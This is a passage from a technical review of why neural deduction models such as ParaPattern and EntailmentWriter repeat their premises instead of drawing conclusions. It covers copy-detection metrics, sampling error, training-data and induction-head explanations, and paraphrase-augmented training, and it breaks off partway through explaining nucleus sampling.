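In one of the 2021 tests, the two premises used different names for the same thing. The first identified RSA as a cryptographic system, and the second described what encryption protocols do. ParaPattern had an average BLEURT score of 0.68 and the version without reworded premises had 0.70, but hand annotation found 87% of ParaPattern's conclusions valid, against 53% of the other's. BLEURT can also score correct answers too low. When Bostrom and colleagues ranked ParaPattern's QASC outputs by score, even those near the bottom combined the two facts sensibly, but in a different form from the reference.

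Dalvi and colleagues counted an intermediate conclusion as correct if its BLEURT score against the reference was above 0.28. On 300 pairs that people had scored, they report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so about 12% of good conclusions fail and 20% of bad ones pass. They do not report separate results for copies. Copies tend to share more words with the reference than other bad conclusions do, so more than 20% of them would probably pass.

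Hong and colleagues describe a further problem with scoring whole trees. The scoring program first matches each intermediate conclusion to one in the reference tree. It treats the final hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion, even though every system receives the hypothesis as input. It also lets several generated sentences match the same reference sentence without penalty. In the paper's example, a tree whose first step is invalid scores a perfect 1.0 for its intermediate conclusions and 0 for its steps. A good score for intermediate conclusions is therefore weak evidence that the model has not been copying.

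### An automatic copy score

A program can also compare an output directly with its premises. The strictest test checks for an identical string. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) uses it to reject any generated sentence identical to one of its inputs. The test produces no false positives, at least where a new conclusion was possible, but it misses copies that differ by even one letter. It would have missed EntailmentWriter's tree-planting sentence, which contains the slip "Plants trees".

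A looser test counts shared runs of words. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls a step redundant if its conclusion shares more than 70% of its three-word runs with an earlier conclusion. The same idea gives a simple copy score for premises:

copy score = the largest share of the output's three-word runs that also occur in any one premise

The table shows this score, ignoring capitalization, for four possible outputs for the RSA premises. For the second score, words are first reduced to their stems, so "lets" matches "let".

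| Output | Right label | Copy score | Score with stems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely | Copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cryptographic systems allow people to exchange messages securely | Copy | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RSA lets people exchange messages securely | New | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RSA allows people to exchange messages securely | New | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the score catches the verbatim copy. It misses the second output, a reworded copy, because "allow" and "to" break up all but one of the shared runs. This is a false negative. The score also gives a false positive by flagging the third output, which is the correct conclusion, but only if the program matches stems and so treats "lets" and "let" as the same word. Any threshold low enough to catch the reworded copy also flags both correct conclusions, since they score higher.

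When a reference conclusion is available, a better rule is to count an output as a copy if it is closer to a premise than to the reference. Distance is the number of words one must add, remove or replace to turn one sentence into the other. The reworded copy is two edits from the second premise and four from the reference, so it counts as a copy. The last output in the table is four edits from the premise and two from the reference, so it does not. The rule labels all four outputs correctly. It would still miss a more thoroughly reworded copy, and it could wrongly flag a valid conclusion that differed from the reference.

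Another approach comes from QASC, for which Khot and colleagues had crowd workers combine two facts and a program reject any result that kept a significant word the facts shared. From "pesticides cause pollution" and "Air pollution harms animals", a worker could conclude that pesticides can harm animals, but not that pollutants can. On a model's output, this check labels all four RSA sentences correctly, because both copies keep "cryptographic systems" and neither correct conclusion does. But it works only when the premises share a word, so it can't be used when one mentions cryptographic systems and the other encryption protocols. It would also reject the valid conclusion about gaps in the fossil record, which repeats one premise in full before adding something new.

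Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, tested two automatic detectors on a related problem, repetition in the long reasoning that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, writes before answering logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles. Four language researchers read steps that the detectors had flagged as repetition. They confirmed 22 of 45 steps flagged by a rule based on repeated word runs, and 28 of 45 flagged by a measure of similarity in meaning. The first detector had found 31% of all the repetitions they confirmed, and the second had found 45%. The word-run rule was also very sensitive to its settings. As originally published, it fired on only 3 of 11,718 solutions, so Li and colleagues had to loosen it.

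In a follow-up, one of the annotators reviewed 45 steps that restated something from earlier. The annotator judged 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own results to be repetition, but only 5 of the 20 that restated facts given in the puzzle. Writing out a given fact can be a normal part of working through a problem. These figures are a reason to check any copy detector by hand before trusting its counts, although they do not carry over directly to single-step conclusions, where the task is to write something new.

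### Sampling error

Most of the hand counts rest on about 100 outputs per model, so chance in the choice of examples matters. A 95% interval shows the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a count. The Wilson interval is a standard choice because it behaves well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of outputs and z = 1.96, its limits are

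(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

On QASC, ParaPattern produced 73 valid conclusions in 100 (interval about 64–81%), and the version without reworded premises produced 16 (about 10–24%). These intervals are so far apart that chance in the choice of examples cannot plausibly explain the difference. BART trained on QASC itself scored 77% (68–84%). Its interval overlaps heavily with ParaPattern's, so the count does not show which of these two models is better.

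The repetition figures are less precise than they look. If Dalvi and colleagues found 29 repeats among 70 invalid steps, the rate is 41%, with an interval of 31% to 53%. As a share of all 100 sampled steps, the intervals for the two possible counts, 23 and 29, together cover 16% to 39%.

The tests with RSA and similar premises are smaller still, with 15 examples for each type of change. Some of the published rates, such as 96%, are impossible with one output for each of 15 examples, so Bostrom and colleagues must have rated several outputs per example. Outputs from the same premises are not independent, since a model that fails on a pair once will probably fail on it again. If each example counts once, the 53% and 87% in the test with mismatched names correspond to 8 and 13 out of 15, and their intervals, 30–75% and 62–96%, overlap.

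Detecting a smaller improvement requires a larger sample. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in copying from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 200 outputs from each model. Testing both models on the same premises can reduce that number. However large the sample, a confidence interval computed from one set of labels doesn't account for other sources of variation, such as differences between annotators or between training runs.

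## Why models copy

The papers from 2021 and 2022 explain premise copying only in passing, usually in a sentence or two. They suggest three causes: the conclusions in the training data look too much like the premises, the input looks too little like the training data, or the premises have no joint conclusion. A fourth possible cause is that pretraining already makes models tend to reproduce text, though most of the evidence for this comes from later research on other tasks. Several causes can act on the same model, but each should produce copying in different circumstances, so experiments could tell them apart.

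### Overlap in the training data

Dalvi and colleagues say EntailmentWriter probably repeats sentences because many intermediate conclusions in its training data share most of their words with an input sentence, but they did not test this. One training step has the premises "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" and "a mirror is a kind of reflective object". The conclusion is the first premise with "reflective object" replaced by "mirror", so twelve of its thirteen words appear in that premise in the same order.

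The RSA conclusion, "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", has six words. The second premise, "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", contains four of them exactly and a fifth up to inflection. Suppose that a model first gives every word of the conclusion a probability of 1/1,000, and then learns to reproduce the second premise but nothing else. The loss on each word is −ln p:

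| Word | In the second premise? | Loss at first | Loss after learning to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | No | 6.91 | 6.91 (p = 0.001) |
| lets | As "let" | 6.91 | 0.51 (p = 0.6) |
| people | Yes | 6.91 | 0.02 (p = 0.98) |
| exchange | Yes | 6.91 | 0.02 (p = 0.98) |
| messages | Yes | 6.91 | 0.02 (p = 0.98) |
| securely | Yes | 6.91 | 0.02 (p = 0.98) |
| Total | | 41.4 | 7.5 |

The model has reduced the loss by 82% without making the inference, because next-token training rewards copying at every position except the one that requires the inference.

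But "RSA" now accounts for 92% of the remaining loss. Training pushes up the score of a correct word in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.999 for "RSA" and 0.02 for "people". Further training on examples like this one would therefore go almost entirely toward learning the inference. Overlap explains why a model learns to copy first, but not why it would still be copying at the end of training. For copying to persist, a copy would have to be nearly right from the first word to the last in many of the training examples.

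MNLI, the recognition dataset with one premise per example, probably fits that description, since an entailed hypothesis can shorten its premise. Bostrom and colleagues hypothesised in 2021 that BART trained on MNLI would put much of its probability on repeating premises, because pairs labelled "entailment" tend to share many words. On their hand-written substitution examples, the group that includes the RSA case, this model had a very low reference perplexity of 2.00, but only 6% of its conclusions were valid and new. The result fits their hypothesis, but MNLI's single-premise format alone might also have caused the copying, because the model never had to combine two premises in training.

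Models trained on QASC and EntailmentBank provide evidence that word overlap alone doesn't explain copying. QASC's conclusions also share many words with their premises, yet BART trained on them gave valid, new conclusions 77% of the time. QASC's automatic check had kept verbatim copies out of the training data, so a model that always copied would have made at least one error in every example. Copying may depend more on how often a complete copy is close to the right answer than on how many words the premises and conclusion share.

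Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the general idea by changing the loss. They trained billion-parameter language models from scratch. For one model, called HAPAX, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a two-token sequence already seen earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, while HAPAX correctly continued only 13.3%. A third model, for which they ignored the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss cannot explain the drop.

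HAPAX did nearly as well as the ordinary model on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. It averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the worked examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the cases where this happened, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had been copying some of its answers.

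This is good evidence that the loss on copyable tokens teaches models to copy. It comes from pretraining, not fine-tuning on inference steps, so applying it to premise copying is an extrapolation. A direct test would fine-tune a step model with the same kind of masking. In the RSA conclusion, with whole words as tokens, the masking would exclude "exchange", "messages" and "securely" from the loss, because each follows the same word as in the premise. It would keep "RSA", "lets" and "people". If that model copied premises as often as a normally trained one, the reward for predicting copied words would not be the cause.

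### Copying as a fallback

A model may also copy because the input is unlike anything it has learned to handle. Bostrom and colleagues found signs of this in their pattern-only model, which they trained on sentences built from fixed patterns without rewording the premises. Its conclusions were valid 55% of the time on the hand-written substitution examples, which stay fairly close to those patterns, but only 16% of the time on QASC, where the sentences vary much more. The MNLI model's conclusions were valid 6% and 8% of the time on the same two sets. These figures don't measure copying directly, but they suggest that the pattern-only model's failures depend on how closely the input resembles the patterns, while the MNLI model's do not.

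The pattern-only model's reference perplexity on QASC is 39.7, against 3.83 for the MNLI model, which prefers to copy. This difference is the evidence for calling the pattern-only model's copying a low-confidence fallback. If a model gives five words of a six-word conclusion a probability of 0.98 each, a perplexity of 3.83 requires a probability of about 1 in 2,900 for the remaining word. This could plausibly happen if the model strongly expects a copy, is wrong about the first word, and then predicts the rest well because the rest of the reference matches the premise. A perplexity of 39.7 would require a probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion for the first word. The pattern-only model more likely predicted several words badly, including some that it could have copied, which doesn't fit a strong general preference for continuing a premise.

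The perplexity is still only indirect evidence of low confidence. It measures the probability of the reference conclusion, which can be tiny because the model is almost certain of some other sentence. The 2021 paper does not report the probability of the copy itself, which is the figure needed here.

A copy can be the most probable output even when its probability is low, because there is only one way to copy a sentence exactly but many ways to word a new conclusion. Suppose a model gives the copy a probability of 10% and gives fifty wordings of valid conclusions 1% each. A system that outputs the most probable sentence will output the copy, while one that samples sentences according to their probabilities will produce a valid conclusion five times as often as the copy. If the copy has a probability of 95%, both systems will nearly always produce it. Comparing the two methods on the same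 inputs would therefore help to distinguish fallback copying from preferred copying.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025) as showing that repetition in generated text has several distinct mechanisms, including uncertainty and overconfidence. This makes it more plausible that there are two kinds of premise copying, but it doesn't show that they exist, because the 2025 work concerns text generation in general.

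If the fallback explanation is right, a single model should copy more often as inputs move further from its training patterns. The explanation would be wrong if the pattern-only model copied just as often on inputs that matched its patterns exactly.

### Premises that do not combine

Step models also tend to copy when two statements have no useful joint conclusion. In 2022, Bostrom and colleagues tried to exploit this tendency in SCSearch. At each step, the system takes the highest-ranked pair of statements from a list, generates a conclusion, and checks whether it entails the goal. If it doesn't, the system adds pairs containing the new conclusion to the list and continues, for up to 20 steps.

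One of the ranking methods they tested, the repetition heuristic, scores a pair by

score = −p(x1 | x1, x2)

where p is the probability that the step model will output the first statement unchanged. The less likely the repetition, the higher the pair ranks.

The table shows the share of goals that the search reached with this and other methods, averaged over ten runs. In Task 1, the system receives only the premises it needs. In Task 2, it receives 25 statements, most of them usually irrelevant.

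| Ranking method | Uses the goal? | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest pairs first (breadth-first) | No | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| Repetition heuristic | No | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Words shared by the pair | No | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| Words shared by the pair and the goal | Yes | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Trained ranking model | No | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Trained ranking model with the goal | Yes | 45.0% | 47.4% |

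The repetition heuristic did worse than no ranking, so it is a poor way to choose which statements to combine. This is only weak evidence against the explanation behind it, because a ranking can fail for other reasons. The most important is that two statements can combine well and still be useless for the proof. Twenty-five statements form 300 pairs, and the search can try at most 20 of them, so the ranking has to take the goal of the proof into account. Every method that ignored the goal did badly on Task 2.

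The heuristic did worse than breadth-first search, which doesn't use the goal either, so missing the goal can't explain the result. Two weaknesses in the formula might. It covers only the first statement, so if "RSA is a cryptographic system" comes first, it leaves out the sentence about exchanging messages, which is the more likely copy. It also doesn't adjust for length. If a model gives each word of a statement a probability of 0.9, the whole statement has a probability of 0.43 at eight words and 0.12 at twenty. The heuristic would therefore tend to favour pairs with a long first statement, whether or not the two statements combine.

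The step model also does not always copy when the premises are incompatible. It sometimes forces unrelated statements together, an error Bostrom and colleagues call "indiscriminate unification". For example, it combined "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" with a statement that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly. The repetition heuristic would rate a pair like this as promising, because the model is unlikely to repeat its input.

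Incompatible premises cannot be the main cause of copying in the MNLI model. On QASC, the best BART model produced valid, new conclusions from 77% of the sampled premise pairs, so at least about that share of pairs can be combined. The MNLI model did so for 8%, failing on 92 of every 100 pairs. At most about 23 of those failures could involve pairs that can't be combined, so at least about 69 involved pairs that can.

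A proper test would give a step model matched premise pairs that differ only in whether they combine. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* provides suitable data. GPT-3.5 wrote ten two-premise deductions for each of fourteen types of reasoning, then produced altered versions of each deduction, including fifteen in which an irrelevant fact replaces one or both premises. The paper uses these pairs to test ranking methods and does not count copies. If a step model repeated premises no more often on the irrelevant pairs than on the originals, this explanation would fail.

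### Pretraining and induction heads

The fallback and incompatible-premises explanations cover when a model copies, but not why it copies instead of producing some other sentence. Pretraining may be the reason. BART is pretrained by denoising, in which the model receives damaged text, for instance with words deleted, and learns to output the original. Much of the correct output is therefore already in the input. A model trained this way might well reproduce its input when fine-tuning hasn't taught it what else to output.

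Two comparisons limit how much BART's pretraining task can explain. EntailmentWriter copied premises even though it is built on T5, whose main pretraining task is to produce only the missing pieces of a text. A model can therefore copy without having learned to restore whole texts. Learning to restore them also doesn't make copying inevitable. ParaPattern started from the same pretrained BART as the MNLI model, and after a single pass through its fine-tuning data, 73% of its conclusions on QASC were valid.

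Pretraining also gives models internal mechanisms for copying. An attention head is a component that lets a model use other tokens in the text when it predicts the next one. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue earlier sequences: if the current token appeared before, the head finds the token that followed it and raises that token's probability. When a model has just written "people" in the RSA example, an induction head would find "people" in the premise and promote "exchange", then "messages", then "securely". This helps equally with a copy and with the correct conclusion. But if the model's first word is "Cryptographic", the same process promotes "systems" and then each following word to the end of the premise.

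In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of copying head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of whole words and help with tasks such as translation. To separate the two, they disabled heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. When they disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7B and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. For example, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and several phrases changed places.

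If step models work the same way, disabling their token heads could turn verbatim copies into reworded ones. The conclusions would be just as redundant, but a detector based on shared runs of words would miss more of them. This is an inference from a different task and architecture. Llama has only a decoder, whereas BART and T5 read the premises with a separate encoder.

It would also be too simple to treat induction heads as the only source of copying. Three further results point to other components:

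- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in small open models. This significantly hurt the ability to continue repeated text in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the ordinary feed-forward block in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect.
- *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which copying ability fell almost steadily as researchers removed more heads, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute.
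- *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, against 13 to 15 in ordinary ones, and they copied better overall.

"Copy bias" is more closely related to premise copying. When a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, a model may reuse an answer from the examples instead of working out the new one. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, identified neurons that favoured copying over generalisation and removed them, which improved results across a range of tasks. This suggests that in some cases the model could already find the right answer, but copying prevented it from giving that answer.

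*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task where copying gives the wrong answer. The prompts define endings for invented words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model sees "zud-or-um" for one big zud and must produce the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um". Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Larger models did not always do better. Pythia-12B favoured the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, favoured the correct one.

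They then tried to suppress copying in SmolLM2-360M, a small model that favoured the copied answer. During further training, they penalised ten attention heads for attending to the ending in the nearest example. The attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form. When they instead added synthetic documents to the training data that defined endings and then used them, the model wrote the correct form for most prompts. This held even when every combination required in a document already appeared there on another word, so the model did not need training on missing combinations.

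If premise copying works in the same way, preventing a model from copying will not by itself make it draw an inference. Dalvi and colleagues suggest changing the loss to encourage conclusions that add something new, but a model that has not learned to combine two premises could satisfy such a loss with a new sentence that does not follow from them. The finding about word endings may not carry over to entailment, however, because joining two word endings is much simpler than combining two statements about the world.

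Şahin and colleagues have released their models from the HAPAX experiment, including an ordinary model and a HAPAX model of the same size, trained on the same text. To test the effect of pretraining, researchers could fine-tune both on the same inference steps and count the premises each copies on unfamiliar inputs. If the two copied equally often, what models learn about copying in pretraining would not be an important cause of premise copying.

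### Ability and tendency

Premise copying reflects a model's tendency to copy, meaning how often it reproduces a text when asked for something else. Much of the research on induction heads instead measures how reliably a model reproduces a text when asked to, which is its ability to copy.

Language models do not always copy accurately. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models to reproduce strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. They also asked the models to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. Every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although all the inputs were well within the length it could process. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

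Accuracy also fell as the strings became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the models mix two methods. One uses a token's position and becomes unreliable as the text gets longer. The other works like an induction head, searching for an earlier stretch of text that matches the last few tokens and copying the token that followed it. In a string of zeros and ones, the same short stretch occurs in many places, so the search can easily find the wrong one. The attention patterns of small models they trained fit this account, but they did not examine the internals of the large models.

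These failures don't make premise copying less likely. A model could fail to copy 2,000 binary digits on request and still repeat a short premise when asked for a conclusion. For example, "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely" has seven different words, so each word has only one possible successor in the sentence, and even a small BART model can reproduce it.

Improving a model's ability to copy does not necessarily increase its tendency to copy either. Wen and colleagues changed how a model represents positions, so that matching tokens on different lines have the same column number. After fine-tuning on copying, the modified 1.4-billion-parameter model copied 100% of one set of 2,000-token strings, compared with 26.8% for a standard model. The two had similar average scores on common-sense reasoning, 46.8% and 45.9%. The paper does not test whether the better copier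 also copied more when it shouldn't.

Fang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt seven models repeated in their reasoning while solving arithmetic problems hidden in long texts. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. This share rose in every model as the prompts grew longer. Some of this overlap is necessary, since a model has to mention the relevant numbers to use them. In DeepSeek-V3.2, correct solutions overlapped more with the relevant facts and less with the filler than incorrect ones did.

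## Paraphrased premises, template coverage and sampling settings

In 2021, Bostrom and colleagues tried to stop BART from copying by changing only its training examples. Their method, ParaPattern, finds suitable sentences in Wikipedia, rearranges each one into premises and a conclusion, and adds versions with the premises reworded by a second language model. They also call the models trained on these examples ParaPattern.

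### From a Wikipedia sentence to a training example

Writers seldom spell out two premises and the obvious conclusion, so complete deductions are rare in ordinary prose. But a single sentence can contain the material for one. *Flexible Operations for Natural Language Deduction* (2021), the first version of the paper, gives the example "In Egypt, herbal teas such as Hibiscus tea are very popular."

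Bostrom and colleagues found such sentences by running a dependency parser over 112 million sentences from Wikipedia. The parser works out how the words in a sentence relate, for instance which noun is the subject of which verb, so the search could look for grammatical patterns as well as particular words. Substitution used six patterns, which cover three ways of introducing an example ("such as", "like" and "including"), attached to either the subject or the object of the main verb. Contraposition used two patterns, a plural subject followed by a "that" clause, as in "Pesticides that contain DDT harm birds", and a plural subject followed by "with", as in "Pesticides with DDT harm birds".

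A filter then removed sentences in which a modifier of the subject, such as "some", would make the inference invalid. If some herbal teas are bitter and hibiscus tea is a herbal tea, it does not follow that hibiscus tea is bitter. After filtering, about 44,000 sentences remained for substitution and 23,000 for contraposition.

Template expansion then splits the sentence into its grammatical parts and reassembles them in a fixed arrangement. Simple rules adjust the grammar, here changing "are" to "is" and "teas" to "tea". In the last stage, a version of the language model PEGASUS fine-tuned for paraphrasing rewords the premises but leaves the conclusion unchanged.

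| | General premise | Identity premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After template expansion | In Egypt, herbal teas are very popular. | Hibiscus tea is a herbal tea. | In Egypt, Hibiscus tea is very popular. |
| After rewording | Herbal teas are popular in Egypt. | A herbal tea is called bing tea. | In Egypt, Hibiscus tea is very popular. |

Bostrom and colleagues sampled two paraphrases for each input and kept the template version in the training set. If every template example gained two paraphrases, the substitution set grew from about 44,000 examples to 132,000, and the contraposition set from about 23,000 to 69,000.

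In the reworded example, PEGASUS has turned hibiscus tea into "bing tea", so the premises no longer mention hibiscus and the conclusion no longer follows from them. It has also dropped "very" from the general premise, though the word remains in the conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues noticed a good deal of such noise and kept it because they hypothesized that training a model to produce clean conclusions from slightly damaged premises would make it more robust.

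They compare this to backtranslation, a technique in machine translation. To train an English-to-German system, developers machine-translate real German sentences into English and train the system to recover the original German. The translation errors are then all in the input, so the system still learns to write real German.

### Why the conclusion stays the same

Before rewording, the tea conclusion closely follows the general premise, so a crude copying rule can predict many of its words. The rule looks up the last word written, finds its first occurrence in the premises, and writes the word that came next there. An induction head does something similar. Starting from "In", and given the correct preceding words at each step, the rule correctly predicts "Egypt", "tea", "is" and "popular", four of the six remaining words. With the reworded premises, it correctly predicts only "Egypt" and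 "is".

Training on the reworded version therefore rewards copying less. When the premise has "popular in Egypt", the model has to predict "very popular" at the end of a sentence, so it must learn to express the premise's content in other words.

Rewording only the premises with PEGASUS avoids two problems. Rewording the conclusion to match the premise, giving "Hibiscus tea is popular in Egypt", would have restored most of the overlap. Rewording it independently would have put PEGASUS's errors, such as "bing tea", into the reference answers, and BART would have learned to repeat them. The third of the training set that was not reworded still rewards copying as much as before.

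ParaPattern's outputs sometimes reword the premises. In three of the RSA tests, the general premise was that certain systems "let people exchange messages securely", and the model concluded that RSA "allows people to exchange messages securely".

### More data from narrower sources

Bostrom and colleagues compared ParaPattern with models trained on other sources, testing them on QASC and on perturbation sets. Perturbation sets are small collections of hand-written items, each either a control example that fits the training template or the same example with one feature changed. The table gives the share of conclusions that were valid and did not merely repeat a premise. The perturbation figures are averages over the five substitution conditions.

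| Training data | Approximate number of examples | Substitution perturbation set | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 135,000 | 4% | 7% |
| MNLI "entailment" pairs | 103,000 | 6% | 8% |
| Wikipedia templates alone | 44,000 | 55% | 16% |
| Wikipedia templates with paraphrases | 132,000 | 87% | 73% |
| QASC | 8,000 | not reported | 77% |
| EntailmentBank | 3,000 | not reported | 72% |

The models trained on the two largest outside sources performed worst. ProofWriter supplied about 45 times as many examples as EntailmentBank, but the model trained on it produced about a tenth as many good conclusions on QASC.

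A likely candidate is template coverage, the range of wordings and sentence structures in the examples. ProofWriter's sentences come from a handful of templates and a small vocabulary, so its 135,000 steps vary little in wording and structure. The model trained on it assigned very low probability to QASC's ordinary English conclusions, with a reference perplexity of 169, against 3.83 for the MNLI model.

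The ProofWriter model's failures were probably not mostly copies, however. On the substitution control items, its outputs averaged a BLEURT score of −1.22, while those of the MNLI model, which tends to repeat premises or lightly compress them, averaged 0.05. If the ProofWriter model had been copying too, its score should have been close to the MNLI model's, because a copied premise shares most of its words with the right answer. Narrow training data can evidently cause failures other than premise copying.

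MNLI needs a different explanation. Its single-premise examples cover many kinds of sentence but the wrong kind of inference, which suggests that varied wording alone is not enough.

The success of the small datasets is less surprising than it looks, because their conclusions combine facts, as the test required, and the model trained on QASC was tested on the same kind of data. ParaPattern's result is stronger because it matched these models without any science examples.

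On EntailmentBank's test items, ParaPattern and the model trained on EntailmentBank both produced valid conclusions for 85% of the steps that the dataset's makers classify as substitution. Over all 100 sampled steps, ParaPattern scored 57% and the EntailmentBank model 69%. About 22 of ParaPattern's 57 valid conclusions came from other kinds of step, such as inferences from an if-then rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing taught the model to generalise from replacing nouns to replacing other kinds of phrase, but they did not run the model trained without paraphrases on these items, so the explanation is untested.

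### The effect of paraphrasing, condition by condition

The most informative comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. The pattern-only model has the same pretrained BART, the same Wikipedia sentences and the same templates as ParaPattern, but no paraphrases. The substitution conditions differ in how the RSA premises and others like them are worded:

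- Control items, such as the original RSA pair, fit the template exactly.
- With a linking-phrase mismatch, the general premise uses another name for the class, such as "encryption protocols".
- With an identity-phrase mismatch, the identity premise no longer has the form "X is a Y". It might read "Dominant cryptographic systems include RSA".
- A double mismatch makes both changes.
- In the number-agreement condition, the general premise contains a later verb that also has to change form, as in "shield web traffic from surveillance and let people communicate securely".

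The contraposition items vary a sentence about pesticides in the same way. The template matches "Pesticides that contain DDT". A postnominal mismatch keeps the restriction after the noun but words it differently ("Pesticides containing DDT"), and a prenominal mismatch puts it before the noun ("DDT-containing pesticides"). In the last condition, the premise already contains a negation, such as "aren't safe for birds".

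| Operation | Condition | Valid, templates alone | Valid, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Control | 100% | 96% |
| | Linking-phrase mismatch | 53% | 87% |
| | Identity-phrase mismatch | 13% | 86% |
| | Double mismatch | 7% | 75% |
| | Number agreement | 100% | 93% |
| Contraposition | Control | 93% | 100% |
| | Postnominal mismatch | 0% | 87% |
| | Prenominal mismatch | 0% | 58% |
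| | Negation in the premise | 60% | 75% |
| QASC (substitution model) | | 16% | 73% |

The models do about equally well on control items, since the difference between 100% and 96% is not meaningful with only 15 examples per condition. They differ more when the wording departs from the template, and some of those differences are too large for the small sample to explain. If each example counts once, the identity-phrase results correspond to about 2 and 13 valid answers out of 15, with 95% intervals of 4–38% and 62–96%.

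The pattern-only model failed because its training data lacked variety in sentence structure. The identity premise had much the same form in every training example, and a change that a human reader would hardly notice cut the model's score from 100% to 13%. Vocabulary was not the problem, since the training sentences came from all over Wikipedia and the model had no trouble with new subjects in the control items.

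Paraphrasing did not completely solve the problem. ParaPattern's worst result, 58%, came from the prenominal condition, perhaps because the paraphraser seldom turned a "that" clause into a compound adjective like "DDT-containing". Other useful variations may also be rare in a paraphraser's output.

### Did copying fall?

The validity figures give only upper limits on copying. On QASC, at most 84% of the pattern-only model's conclusions and at most 27% of ParaPattern's were copies.

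*Flexible Operations for Natural Language Deduction* contains more direct evidence for the perturbation sets. It lists each model's perplexity on a repetition of the premises and on the correct conclusion. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Condition | Templates alone: correct conclusion | Templates alone: repeated premises | With paraphrases: correct conclusion | With paraphrases: repeated premises |
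|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution control | 1.01 | 7.97 | 1.08 | 5.01 |
| Linking-phrase mismatch | 1.46 | 2.38 | 1.39 | 3.72 |
| Identity-phrase mismatch | 4.39 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 3.04 |
| Double mismatch | 8.37 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 2.51 |
| Number agreement | 2.53 | 4.34 | 1.93 | 3.58 |
| Contraposition control | 1.01 | 7.92 | 1.10 | 5.15 |
| Postnominal mismatch | 2.23 | 2.43 | 1.39 | 2.90 |
| Prenominal mismatch | 7.08 | 1.74 | 1.79 | 3.63 |
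| Negation in the premise | 2.32 | 4.17 | 2.01 | 3.39 |

The pattern-only model assigns a higher per-token probability to repetition than to the correct conclusion in three of the nine conditions: the identity-phrase, double and prenominal mismatches. Bostrom and colleagues identify the same three as the cases in which the model tends to repeat its inputs. In all nine conditions, ParaPattern assigns the higher probability to the correct conclusion, while the MNLI model assigns it to repetition.

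The preference is clearer in whole sentences. If each word counted as one token, the pattern-only model's double-mismatch figures would give a copy of a seven-word premise a probability of about 26%, and a correct six-word conclusion about 1 in 340,000. ParaPattern's figures would give the copy about 1 in 630 and the correct conclusion 1 in 25.

On the double-mismatch items, the model had little confidence in the right answer but a good deal in the copy, which had a 26% chance of appearing word for word. Bostrom and colleagues' description of this model's copying as a low-confidence fallback may suit QASC, but it fits these items poorly. The model did copy more as the wording moved away from its templates, as the fallback explanation predicts.

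This measure can differ from what the model generates. In the postnominal condition, the pattern-only model slightly prefers the correct conclusion when given the correct earlier words, but none of its own outputs were valid. The figures are good evidence that paraphrasing reduced the preference for copying in the worst conditions, but they don't show how many outputs were copies.

### Nucleus sampling

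Whether paraphrasing works depends on how much the paraphraser changes. Bostrom and colleagues controlled this with nucleus sampling, which chooses each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It rescales the probabilities in this set so that they add up to 1, then draws one token at random according to them.

Suppose a paraphraser is rewording "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely". It has written the first two words and assigns these probabilities to the next one:

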